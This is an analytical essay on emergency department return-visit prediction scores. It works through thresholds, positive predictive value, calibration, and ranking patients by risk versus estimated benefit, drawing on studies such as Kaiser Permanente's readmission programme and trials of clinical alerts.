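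Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on this target, because they tested their model at a hospital whose data they had not used to build it. They trained it on 2019 visits to two urban EDs. An algorithm first sorted patients into a high-risk and a low-risk cluster. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of risk factors into a probability, then combined the cluster with 20 other items from the record. On visits to the same EDs that were held back from training, the AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an older score based on age, blood pressure, pulse, chronic illness and length of stay. The regression did almost as well without the clusters.

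The AUC fell to 0.75 at a third ED. Zhang and colleagues suspect the drop came from differences in patients and working habits, since many of the model's inputs record what clinicians chose to order.

### From the AUC to a day's flags

A department turns a ranking into flags by setting a threshold. It then needs to know the score's sensitivity (here, the share of return admissions flagged) and specificity (the share of other patients left unflagged) at that threshold. At the third ED, sensitivity was 0.37 and specificity was 0.93.

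With a sensitivity of 0.37, the score flags 144 of the example department's 390 return admissions a year and misses 246. With a specificity of 0.93, it also flags 7% of the other 49,610 patients, or 3,473 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return admission | 144 | 246 | 390 |
| No return admission | 3,473 | 46,137 | 49,610 |
| Total | 3,617 | 46,383 | 50,000 |

The department gets about ten flags a day. Of 3,617 flags, 144 preceded a return admission, a positive predictive value of 4%, so staff must attend to 25 flagged patients for each case they find. The predictive value is low despite a specificity of 0.93 because the score wrongly flags 7% of patients who have no return admission, and these patients outnumber those who have one by 127 to 1.

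If the 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain is flagged, her estimated chance of a return admission rises from 0.78% to 4%. That is five times the average, but she is still very unlikely to have one. If she is not flagged, her chance falls only to 0.53%.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more returns but also produces more false flags. *Predicting 72-hour and 9-day return to the emergency department using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2019) reports figures that show this trade-off. The study used 330,631 discharges from two EDs in one American city to predict any return within 72 hours. The AUC was 0.76 with 1,500 items from each record and 0.75 with only those available at triage. The table applies the results for the triage version to the example department, assuming the study's return rate of 8.9%, or 4,450 returns a year.

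| Threshold | Flags a year | Correct flags | False flags | Returns missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 450 | 400 | 50 | 4,050 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 710 | 240 | 3,740 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1,940 | 1,070 | 870 | 3,380 | 55% |

Each lower threshold adds patients who are less likely to return than those already on the list. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 adds about 500 flags, of which 62% are correct. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds about 1,000, of which only 36% are correct. A department thinking of widening its list should check what share of the added flags are correct, because the overall figure of 55% makes them look more accurate than they are.

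These values are far above 4%, although the AUC is the same as at Zhang's third ED. One reason is that any return is about eleven times as common as a return admission. Another is that the patients who returned had averaged 17 earlier ED visits, compared with 2.4 for the rest. The patients the model scores highest are probably people the staff already know well. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone with more than five visits in a year, which made returns harder to predict and the flags more informative.

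Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In the example department, a point of sensitivity is about four return admissions and a point of specificity is 496 false flags, so this method can add up to 127 false flags to catch one more return admission. A department whose nurses can phone ten patients a day would do better to flag the ten highest scores each day.

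The same threshold can also flag very different shares of patients at different EDs. In the test data from the original EDs, Zhang's model caught every return admission, but its specificity was only 0.56, so it flagged about 45% of patients. Zhang and colleagues then applied the model unchanged to the third ED, where it flagged about 7%, although return admissions were nearly as common there. In the example department, those rates would produce 61 and 10 flags a day, respectively. To estimate its workload, a hospital has to run the model on its own past records first.

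### Newer models

Most later models predict any early return. In Kaohsiung, Juang and colleagues' 2025 model had an AUC of 0.705, or 0.747 with a simpler coding of vital signs and other items. Their paper cites a review that found 0.75 hard to exceed. For their 2026 model, they kept the doctors' notes as free text instead of converting them to diagnosis codes. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models in predicting 72-h emergency department unscheduled return visits* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network designed for tabular data and trained on visits to a Shanghai hospital. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (Hsu, Jhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the changes in patients' vital signs during their stay at National Taiwan University Hospital. The team also predicted high-risk returns, such as those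 that end in intensive care.

| Model and test data | Event | Rate of event | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, third ED | Return admission | 0.78% | 0.75 | 0.37 | 4% |
| Juang and colleagues, 2026 model | Any return | 4.8% | 0.85 | 0.72 | About 20% |
| Fan and colleagues | Any return | 16.8% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Hsu and colleagues, 2020–2022 | Any return | About 5% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 13% |
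| Hsu and colleagues, 2020–2022 | High-risk return | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.6% |

The Shanghai model has the highest positive predictive value largely because so many of the hospital's patients return. At a hospital where 4.4% return, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of 13% instead of 39%. Fan and colleagues also excluded patients who came back between the third and the seventh day, which makes the two groups easier to separate than they would be in practice, because nobody can tell at discharge which patients those will be.

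The 2026 Kaohsiung result is a large improvement, but Juang and colleagues tested the model on randomly chosen visits from the same hospital and years. Zhang's model also did well in that kind of test, but its AUC fell by 0.12 elsewhere. Juang and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.6%, the share of all patients the model classified correctly. Accuracy is of little use for rare events. Only 4.8% of the patients returned, so a model that flagged nobody would be about 95% accurate. The 20% in the table follows from their other figures.

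Even a model with a good AUC can produce mostly false alerts when the event is as rare as a high-risk return. On the 2020–2022 data, staff would have had to look at about 180 flagged patients to find one such return. Hsu and colleagues estimate that a hospital with 300 visits a day would get only 13 alerts a day, by multiplying 300 by the positive predictive value of 4.28% from their earlier test data. But positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, not the share of patients who are flagged. Their later results imply that the model flagged about 22% of patients, which would be 66 alerts a day at that hospital.

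### Language models

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TIR-EC*, gave large language models access to ED records and asked for the probability that each patient would return within 3, 7 or 14 days. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC, at 0.676. A small language model that they trained with guidance from a tree model reached 0.664, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.625, and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.609. The percentages reported for most models are consistent with a test sample containing only 49 returns, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

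Most of the general-purpose models rarely predicted a return, and GPT-5.6 Sol identified only 2% of returns. Several medical models instead flagged nearly every patient. Hu and colleagues also examined 100 errors by a small language model on ED records and found that it had usually retrieved the relevant evidence but weighted it incorrectly. For instance, it treated borderline vital signs as unimportant when a tree model correctly treated them as a warning.

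GPT-4, an older language model, also flagged far too many cases in a related task, choosing which past return visits needed a quality review. In *Emergency Department Revisit Quality Review Screening*, Handler, Robles-Granda and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians and GPT-4 the diagnoses from 99 pairs of visits. The clinicians marked between 7% and 21% of the pairs for follow-up. GPT-4 marked 94%, though the researchers had done little to refine its instructions.

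### Reading a score as a probability

A score is well calibrated if its percentages match the actual rates of return admission. Among 100 patients with a score of 4%, about four should have a return admission. A department that phones the ten highest scorers each day only needs the score to rank patients well. If the department shows doctors a percentage, or weighs the risk against the cost of a bed, the score also needs to be well calibrated.

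Common training methods can spoil calibration. Because returns are rare, developers often duplicate returning patients, generate artificial ones or discard some of the patients who didn't return, until the two groups are about the same size. The model then learns from data in which about half the patients return, so its probabilities tend to be much too high unless someone corrects them. Hsu and colleagues, who balanced their data in this way, describe a patient with a score of 0.63 as having a better than even chance of a high-risk return, but only 4.3% of the patients the model flagged in the same test data had one.

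Fan and colleagues checked calibration and found it acceptable for their chosen model and better for a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees. Zhang and colleagues report no calibration for their model, which is common. According to *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, most evaluations in this field cover only one aspect of performance, typically the ranking that the AUC measures.

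### Which patients the model finds

The overall AUC can hide large differences between illnesses. At the EDs where Zhang and colleagues built their model, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with urinary infections and 0.58, little better than guessing, for those with heart failure. Both figures rest on few cases, because the test data included only about a tenth of the 508 return admissions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model depends on a "data prodrome", a pattern of warning signs already in the record when the patient leaves. A worsening infection often produces such signs, including a fever, a fast pulse or abnormal blood tests. But nearly all patients with heart failure may have abnormal records, and which of them return may depend on missed tablets or fluid that builds up at home. A score calculated at discharge cannot include those later events.

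A chart review supports this explanation. Three emergency physicians read the charts of 160 return admissions from the original EDs, the 80 with the highest scores and the 80 with the lowest. Infections accounted for 40% of the high-scoring cases and 11% of the low-scoring ones, while general medical diagnoses were more common among the low-scoring cases. The reviewers linked 27.5% of the high-scoring cases and 17.5% of the low-scoring ones to a physician's decision, such as a wrong diagnosis or a failure to reassess the patient. That difference could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the model identifies physicians' mistakes in particular.

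If the 27.5% applied to the example department, about 40 of its 144 correct flags, or one in every 90 of all its flags, would involve a physician's decision that might have gone differently.

### What a 4% yield can justify

Whether 4% is good enough depends on what staff do with the flag. For each patient who would have had a return admission, 24 others get the same extra attention. The attention is worthwhile only if its benefit to that one patient, allowing for the chance that it fails, outweighs the burden of giving it to all 25.

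A phone call could meet that standard. If each call takes 15 minutes, 3,617 calls take about 900 hours a year, or two and a half hours a day. The nurse would spend a little over six hours on the phone for each patient reached who will return and be admitted, and each of the other patients would lose 15 minutes. The score's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the calls help, but a hospital could reasonably spend that much time to find out.

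A second examination by a senior doctor before discharge is harder to justify. Ten 20-minute examinations a day would take more than three hours of that doctor's time. They would also add little if the score mainly flagged patients the first doctor was already worried about. Zhang and colleagues leave comparing the score with doctors' own judgement to future work.

Of the 390 return admissions, 246 follow a discharge without a flag, so staff have no reason to give unflagged patients shorter advice or less follow-up than before.

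The score is not accurate enough to justify admitting patients because it flags them. If the example department admitted every flagged patient for just two nights, these patients would fill about 20 beds every night of the year, and 96% of them would not have returned and been admitted if they had gone home. Scores that predict any return have higher positive predictive values, but this does not make admission more reasonable, because most patients who return go home again without being admitted.

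## Deciding who gets the extra attention: high risk and likely benefit

A nurse with time for ten calls a day will probably call the ten patients with the highest scores. This works well if those patients are also the ones a call would help most. But a return-visit score estimates what will happen under usual care and contains no information about what a call would change.

### Risk and benefit

A patient's benefit from an intervention is their risk without it minus their risk with it. If 100 patients each have a 12% risk of a return admission and a phone call lowers it to 11%, calling all of them prevents one return admission. If another 100 each have a 6% risk and a call lowers it to 3%, calling them prevents three. A nurse who has time for only 100 calls and ranks patients by risk will call the first group, preventing one return admission instead of three.

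Ranking by risk would be correct if calls removed the same proportion of everyone's risk. If calls removed a quarter, they would prevent three return admissions in the 12% group and 1.5 in the 6% group. Because the 12% group has twice the risk, it is the better choice unless the share of risk that calls remove there is less than half the share they remove in the 6% group. In the example, calls remove a twelfth of the risk in the 12% group and half in the 6% group.

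Extra attention can help sicker patients less. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, mention a comatose patient on a ventilator, for whom a care manager can do little until much later in the recovery. Someone who has just started insulin may have a lower risk, but timely help could prevent a complication. After an ED visit, a call may do little for a man who has come thirty times this year because he has no family doctor, but a lot for a patient who misunderstood how to take an antibiotic.

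*Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) uses the terms "lost causes" and "sure things" for people at the two ends of the scale, whose behaviour a nudge will not change. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) found this pattern outside medicine, in an experiment with reminders to more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid. In one year, reminding everyone raised early renewals by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. The researchers estimate that their preferred rule would achieve about 75% of the full benefit by reminding half of the students.

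Nobody can observe the benefit to a single patient, because each patient either gets the call or doesn't. Researchers have to estimate the benefit by comparing similar patients who did and didn't get the call, so they need records from a programme that is already running.

### Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program

The fullest medical evidence comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals. It covers readmissions rather than returns to the ED. Of the hospital stays, 12.4% led to an unplanned readmission within 30 days, about sixteen times the rate of return admissions in the example department.

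*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) describes how the programme works. At 6 a.m. on the planned day of discharge, software calculates each patient's risk of unplanned readmission or death within 30 days. Patients at 25% or more enter the programme automatically. A case manager visits them at the bedside, phones within 48 hours of their return home to go through the discharge instructions, books an appointment with their family doctor, and then phones every week until day 30. Patients at 45% or more get calls every other day in the first week. Those below 25% get usual care.

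Staff reached 35.7% of patients in the initial outreach, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients*.

*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,539,285 hospital stays from before and after the programme began. Kaiser assigned 80,424 of the later patients to the programme. The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Readmissions fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), or about one fewer for every 40 patients assigned. Deaths within 30 days did not fall (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.95 to 1.04), although an earlier analysis had suggested about 300 fewer a year.

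The researchers also compared patients just above and just below the 25% threshold, who should be much alike. Readmissions were 2.7 points lower with the programme and deaths were 0.7 points lower, though the interval for deaths only just excludes zero. The only sign that the programme saved lives therefore came from the lowest-risk patients in it.

### Estimating which patients gained

That result raised the possibility that Kaiser was helping the wrong people. Patients below the threshold accounted for 63.3% of all readmissions because there were so many of them. In the 2020 paper, Marafino and colleagues used a causal forest to estimate how much the programme would help each patient. This method repeatedly splits patients into small groups with similar records, compares readmissions between those who had the programme and those who did not, and averages the results over thousands of splits.

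The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank towards zero as risk rose further. The researchers then calculated what would happen if Kaiser chose the patients with the largest estimated benefit at each level of risk.

| Who enters the programme | Patients a year | Readmissions prevented | Patients per readmission prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 25% risk or more (the existing rule) | 39,985 | 1,246 | 33 |
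| Top 10% by estimated benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| Top 20% by estimated benefit | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% by estimated benefit | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

The paper's abstract emphasises that the new approach could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions, but this would require enrolling two and a half times as many patients. With the same number of patients, the estimate falls to twice as many readmissions prevented.

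Even the doubling was probably an overestimate. No patient below 25% had been assigned to the programme, so the model had to infer their benefit from people at higher risk who resembled them in other ways. The estimate is also subject to regressional Goodhart again, with estimated benefit as the measure, because it uses the same predictions to choose patients and to add up their gains. If the model overstates a patient's benefit, that patient is more likely to be chosen and then adds too much to the total.

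For some patients, the model estimated that the programme made readmission more likely. These patients tended to be sicker when they left, and Marafino and colleagues suggest that some of their readmissions were necessary. A case manager who explains which symptoms should bring a patient back may well cause a necessary readmission. If a benefit score in the ED were trained to reduce return admissions, a nurse's call that brought back the woman with abdominal pain would count as a failure, and patients like her would be ranked low. Predicting benefit therefore does not solve the problem of a poor proxy and may make it worse, because the model gives priority to patients whose returns are easiest to prevent, whether or not those returns should be prevented.

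### The randomised test

Kaiser next extended the programme to patients whose predicted risk was below 25%, and Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) tested the extension in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*. They used one model to predict a patient's readmission risk with the programme and another to predict it without, and took the difference as the patient's predicted benefit. From May to December 2022, 19 hospitals randomly assigned 9,959 patients with low risk and high predicted benefit to the programme or usual care.

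In the programme group, 7.7% of patients had a readmission within 30 days, compared with 8.2% under usual care. The risk ratio was 0.94, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.07, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the programme prevents one readmission for every 200 patients assigned. At the most favourable end of the interval, it prevents one for every 68, compared with one for every 16 or 23 in the earlier estimates. The comparison with those estimates is rough, because this was a different score applied only to low-risk patients, and not everyone assigned took part. Some patients declined, and case managers closed other referrals because the patient already had home nursing or needed a different kind of help.

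The trial was also too small to reliably detect the 10% relative reduction in readmissions that the researchers were looking for. They planned for about 9,000 patients, but at a readmission rate of 8.2%, a conventional calculation gives a required sample of more than 30,000.

Marafino and colleagues put more weight on a before-and-after comparison. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions fell from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it and stayed near that level afterwards. The programme can't explain most of this fall. Half of the trial patients received usual care, and if the programme had caused the fall, the two groups would have differed by much more than half a percentage point. The pre-trial period, from March 2019 to April 2022, also included the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic.

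Every patient in the trial had a high predicted benefit, so the result is evidence about whether the programme helps such patients. It cannot show whether the programme helps them more than it would help patients with lower scores or patients at high risk. To find that out, Kaiser would have to randomise patients or hospitals to selection by predicted benefit or selection by risk.

Records from before the trial show how ordinary data can mislead. Case managers had picked some low-risk patients for the programme by hand, and 12.5% of them were readmitted or died, compared with 9.9% of those they did not pick. After adjustment for recorded differences, the chosen patients still had a 15% higher risk. The most likely explanation is that case managers chose people who looked unwell. An ED that trained a benefit score on the patients its nurses had decided to phone could easily conclude that phone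 calls cause returns.

### Benefit scores elsewhere

Sheth and colleagues report a much larger effect among 9,266 people on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. Care teams in Washington State served two groups of clinics and worked from monthly lists of the 30% of patients at highest risk. From September 2024, one group of clinics re-ranked its list by predicted benefit. Only 20.4% of patients in the top third by risk were also in the top third by predicted benefit. The benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, refused prescriptions or a recent loss of secure access to food.

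Over the next four months, the clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer ED visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than expected, a drop of about half from 187.5. That is a surprisingly large effect for reordering a list. The teams engaged only about 31% of patients, and the reported effect among those patients (208 per 1,000) would account for about 64 of the 92. Chance or some other difference between the clinics would have to explain the rest. The five researchers did not assign clinics at random, and four of them work for Waymark, the company that provides the service and could profit from the algorithm.

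A benefit score also may not work as well in a programme other than the one it was trained on. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, took a score trained on one case-management programme in Wisconsin and tested it in the programme that replaced it. In the old programme, a nurse and a social worker contacted each patient about three times a month. In the new one, a nurse with a much larger caseload did so about once. Among high-risk patients in the new programme, those with high benefit scores still had fewer hospital events than similar patients outside it. Among moderate-risk patients with high benefit scores, there was no difference. An ED therefore cannot assume that a score trained on 30 days of case management will identify the patients who would benefit from one phone call.

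Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by expected benefit, using data from five randomised trials on subjects including job training, acupuncture for headaches and small school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to gain more, but risk explained little of the variation in benefit. When a model had to estimate benefit from each person's recorded information, ranking by benefit clearly beat ranking by risk only in the trial of class sizes.

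Ranking by benefit did better in all five trials when the researchers gave the model some of the outcomes in advance, to simulate a much more accurate model. This test favoured ranking by benefit, because the researchers ranked people partly by the same outcomes they used to judge the ranking. The result suggests what an organisation could gain with excellent data, but the data from most of these trials were not good enough to achieve that gain.

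### The case for ranking by risk

Any hospital that records returns can train a risk score, even if nobody has tried the extra help yet. A benefit score needs far more data. Suppose the example department wants to know whether calls lower flagged patients' risk of returning from 4% to 3%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need a randomised trial with about 10,600 patients, or three years' worth of flagged patients. It would need about four times as many to learn whether one half of the patients benefits more than the other, if the difference is as large as the average benefit.

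Risk and benefit sometimes go together. Doctors allocate donor livers by the MELD score, which predicts death within three months, and Marafino and colleagues cite this as a case where the patients in most danger gain the most. *Allocating Scarce Resources in Real Time to Reduce Heart Failure Readmissions* (Amarasingham, Patel and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme that directed largely existing resources to higher-risk patients with heart failure. Readmissions fell among patients with heart failure, but did not fall significantly among patients with pneumonia or heart attacks, whom the programme left out.

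Other trials in high-risk patients are less encouraging. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* tested education before discharge and two phone calls afterwards, which is close to what an ED might offer. The intervention did not reduce readmission or death, and deaths increased by a small but significant amount. In Singapore, *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* found readmission rates of 28.5% with a care programme and 33.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither trial included lower-risk patients, so the results do not show that such patients would have done better.

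The moral argument for ranking by risk is that a hospital owes most to the patients in greatest danger, even if its help does less for them. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong this preference would have to be to justify ranking by risk in cases where ranking by benefit worked better. A decision-maker would usually have to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as highly as the same gain to someone at the 25th. Few hospitals would openly defend a weight that large. But the calculation includes only outcomes, and some people think that patients in danger have a claim to attention whatever it achieves.

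A better objection to ranking by benefit is that the estimates reflect the help as staff delivered it in the past. If a department had no interpreters, its calls would have done little for patients who spoke another language, and a benefit score would rank those patients low. When a patient has a high risk but a low estimated benefit, the department should look for a different kind of help. Marafino and colleagues suggest specialist or palliative care for some of these patients.

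For now, most EDs would do best to rank patients by risk and have staff review the list before calling anyone. *Integrating care for high-risk patients in England using the virtual ward model* makes the general point that programmes to avoid hospital stays need patients who are both at high risk and likely to respond. A nurse reviewing the list can skip a patient who already has a home-care team, pass a suspected missed diagnosis to a doctor, and spend the time on patients with a problem that a call can solve. The nurse's judgement may be wrong, but it at least takes account of whether a call could help.

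### The threshold as a staffing budget

Staff hours limit how far down the list a department can go, whichever ranking it uses. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, simulated this limit with 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to a readmission through an ED. In the simulation, a clinician sees up to eight of the highest-risk patients per working day before discharge. The table shows how many of the patients seen would later be readmitted.

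| Model | AUC | Score available | Found, Mondays only | Found, Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results | 0.85 | From the day after surgery | 258 | 672 |
| Without laboratory results | 0.73 | From the end of surgery | 155 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.74 | On the day of discharge | 91 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.72 | On the day of discharge | 86 | 437 |

The model without laboratory results has almost the same AUC as LACE, an established readmission score, but on the Monday schedule it finds 70% more readmissions because LACE gives a score only on the day of discharge. A clinician who works only on Mondays can therefore use LACE to choose only among patients who leave that day. The number of working days matters even more, since the weakest model used five days a week finds far more readmissions than the best model used once a week. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*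 (2025) similarly concludes that in public programmes, expanding the capacity to screen people can be worth more than improving the predictions.

However, the clinician finds fewer cases with each extra day. With the best model, 30% of the patients seen on Mondays would be readmitted, compared with 20% of those added by working on Wednesdays too and 10% of those added by the other three days. Mišić and colleagues assume that the clinician prevents a tenth of the readmissions found, whatever the patient's risk. If so, going from two days a week to five still saves slightly more than it costs. If the clinician prevented only 8%, the three extra days would lose money. The right number of patients therefore depends on how well the help works, so a hospital cannot set a sensible threshold from the risk score alone.

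Timing is tighter in the ED, where the patient is home within hours and an early return means one within 72 hours. If the nurse in the example department works Monday to Friday, a patient who leaves on Friday evening gets a call on Monday, when only hours of that period are left. By then there are 30 flagged patients to call from Friday, Saturday and Sunday, which takes seven and a half hours at 15 minutes a call. Paying someone to make calls on weekends might help more than buying a better model.

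The department also has to choose between a fixed cut-off and a ranked list. With a fixed cut-off, a flag means the same risk every day, but a department that averages ten flags a day can easily get five one day and fifteen the next. A ranked list keeps the workload steady, but a patient who would get a call on a quiet day might not get one on a busy day. In the randomised test, Kaiser set a separate cut-off for each hospital to match the number of patients its staff could follow up, so a patient's chance of entering the programme depended partly on local staffing.

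A ranked list works well for calls the next morning, because the nurse can see all of the previous day's patients at once. It doesn't work for a second examination before discharge, because nobody knows at two in the afternoon whether a patient's score will be among the day's ten highest. A department that wants a senior doctor to see flagged patients before they leave needs a fixed cut-off, which it can set from past records so that the busiest shifts remain manageable.

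## Foreseeing side effects: clinicians' decisions, crowding and patients without a flag

A flag meant to guide phone calls can also change what doctors do, if they can see it. Some will order another scan or keep the patient in hospital, while others will ignore the flag or worry less about patients who don't have one.

### How an admission removes a return from the count

Admitting a patient at the index visit rules out an early return, whether or not the patient needed the bed. The example department's figures show how much this can make the count of early returns look better than it should.

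The score flags 3,617 of the example department's patients a year, and 144 of them go on to have a return admission. Suppose doctors admit one flagged patient in five, choosing no better than chance. That adds about 723 admissions a year. A fifth of the 144 return admissions, or 29, can no longer happen, so the department's yearly count of return admissions falls from 390 to 361, which a manager would see as a 7% improvement. But 694 of the 723 patients would not have had a return admission, so the hospital makes about 25 extra admissions for each return it removes from the count.

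The figure would look even better if doctors were better at judging which patients to admit. If the patients they chose to admit were twice as likely to have a return admission as the average flagged patient, the count would fall by 58, whether or not being admitted helped those patients.

Dividing returns by discharges helps only a little. The extra admissions reduce discharges to 49,277, but the rate still falls from 0.78% to 0.73%, an improvement of 6% instead of 7%.

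Admission rates differ enough among California hospitals to show the effect in real data. Baehr, Fought and colleagues, in *Revisits After Emergency Department Discharge for Conditions with High Disposition-Decision Variability*, examined 1.4 million ED discharges from 2017. For each condition, they compared the quarter of hospitals that sent home the smallest share of patients with the quarter that sent home the largest, after adjusting for age, sex, insurance and other illnesses. They counted any return to an ED within 30 days, a much longer period than 72 hours. The figures in the last two columns of the table are rough, because they are the paper's median discharge rates multiplied by its median revisit rates.

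| Condition | Sent home, high-admitting hospitals | Sent home, low-admitting hospitals | Revisits per 100 discharges, high-admitting | Revisits per 100 discharges, low-admitting | Revisits per 100 patients seen, high-admitting | Revisits per 100 patients seen, low-admitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mental status | 73% | 96% | 34 | 30 | 25 | 29 |
| Chronic lung disease flare-up | 69% | 90% | 28 | 26 | 19 | 23 |
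| Chest pain | 83% | 98% | 20 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Skin infection | 76% | 91% | 29 | 30 | 22 | 27 |
| Fainting | 77% | 98% | 16 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Urinary infection | 84% | 97% | 23 | 24 | 19 | 23 |

Among patients who went home, revisits were about equally common in both groups of hospitals. Per 100 patients seen, the high-admitting hospitals had fewer revisits for five of the six conditions because they sent fewer patients home. A hospital that reports a plain count of returns can therefore look better by admitting more people, even if the patients it discharges do no better than those elsewhere.

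Baehr and colleagues conclude that hospitals may be able to send more people home without causing more revisits. But revisit rates don't include deaths, and the team cites a study of Medicare patients (mostly Americans over 65) in which hospitals with higher discharge rates had three times the death rate after discharge. Another Medicare study, of patients who had fainted, found no link between discharge rates and later harm.

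### Whether doctors who admit more save more lives

Extra admissions might still be worth the beds if they saved lives. Coussens and Ly (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, which covers 2.1 million visits for chest pain, shortness of breath or abdominal pain to 105 EDs run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They compared doctors within the same ED and adjusted for the time of the visit, the room, the triage urgency, and the patient's age and sex. They found no relation between how often a doctor admitted people and the patients' earlier illnesses, which they had left out of the adjustment. This makes it more likely that the differences in admission rates came from the doctors and not from their patients.

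For chest pain, doctors at the 90th percentile of admission rates admitted 56.6% of their patients, and doctors at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6%. Yet patients of the high-admitting doctors were no less likely to die within a week, 30 days or a year. High-admitting doctors also ordered more scans and blood tests. Of the chest-pain patients they admitted, 31.0% left within 24 hours, compared with 24.8% for the low-admitting doctors, which suggests that more of them had not needed to stay. Coussens and Ly counted observation stays as admissions, but got the same results when they counted these stays as discharges.

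Over the 30 days after a visit for chest pain, patients of doctors who admit less spent an average of 1.54 days in an ED or on a ward, compared with 1.96 days for patients of doctors who admit more. If the low-admitting doctors were merely postponing admissions, their patients would eventually spend as much time in hospital as other patients, or more if the delay made them sicker.

The Medicare finding of more deaths after discharge does not necessarily contradict this. A hospital that sends home more of its sicker patients will have more deaths among the people it discharges, even if admission would not have saved them. Coussens and Ly avoided this problem by counting deaths among all the patients a doctor saw, including those admitted. They also compared doctors who shared the same wards, nurses and scanners, while the Medicare study compared whole hospitals.

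Only about a tenth of the patients in their study were women, and counting deaths misses other harms that admission might prevent, such as pain, disability or worry. Doctors who admit few patients may also be unusually good at spotting who needs admission, so the results don't show that it would be safe to make every doctor admit fewer patients. The main difficulty in applying the results to the flag is that high-admitting doctors were following a general habit, whereas a flag picks out particular patients. A score that identified people who would benefit from admission could do better than that habit, but a return-visit score estimates only the risk of coming back.

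If the example department's 723 extra admissions last an average of 2.5 days, they use about 1,800 bed-days a year. The 29 return admissions they replace would have used about 150, based on the average stay of 5.16 days that Sabbatini and colleagues found. The policy would therefore improve the return figure by 7% while using about twelve times as many bed-days as it saved.

### How much an alert changes care

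One flagged patient in five is an assumption, and doctors might respond to far fewer. The best evidence on how alerts affect clinicians' behaviour comes from patients already in hospital. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up that warned of a sudden drop in kidney function, which clinicians often miss because it causes no symptoms. They randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, the pop-up appeared, with a link to suggested tests, when a doctor or another clinician who could write orders opened the record.

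The alert changed care slightly. Of the patients with an alert, 38.4% got an order for an intravenous drip within a day, compared with 34.8% of those without one, and 17.0% had a urine test, compared with 14.9%. Doctors were also more likely to list the kidney injury among the patient's problems. The main outcome did not improve. The injury got worse, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group.

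The most worrying result came from the two non-teaching hospitals. Among their 765 patients, 15.6% of those with an alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were if anything slightly less common with the alert. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals but not to group them by teaching status, so the contrast could partly result from looking at the data in several ways. However, the death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, which makes an unusually healthy comparison group a less likely explanation.

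The researchers looked for a cause, but neither extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert, nor the number of other alerts explained the deaths. They suggest that alerts may distract staff from more important care or push them to act unnecessarily, perhaps because they fear being sued if they don't act. A return flag could easily create the same fear. A doctor who sends a flagged patient home may have to explain why, but few people will ask why a doctor kept the patient another night.

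Other trials suggest that the deaths may not be typical, but they offer little evidence that alerts save lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Deaths were about as common with alerts as without them (risk ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Referrals to kidney specialists rose by 45% and dialysis by 16%, though the evidence for both increases is of very low certainty. Dialysis can save lives, but alerts can also lead doctors to start it in patients who would have recovered without it.

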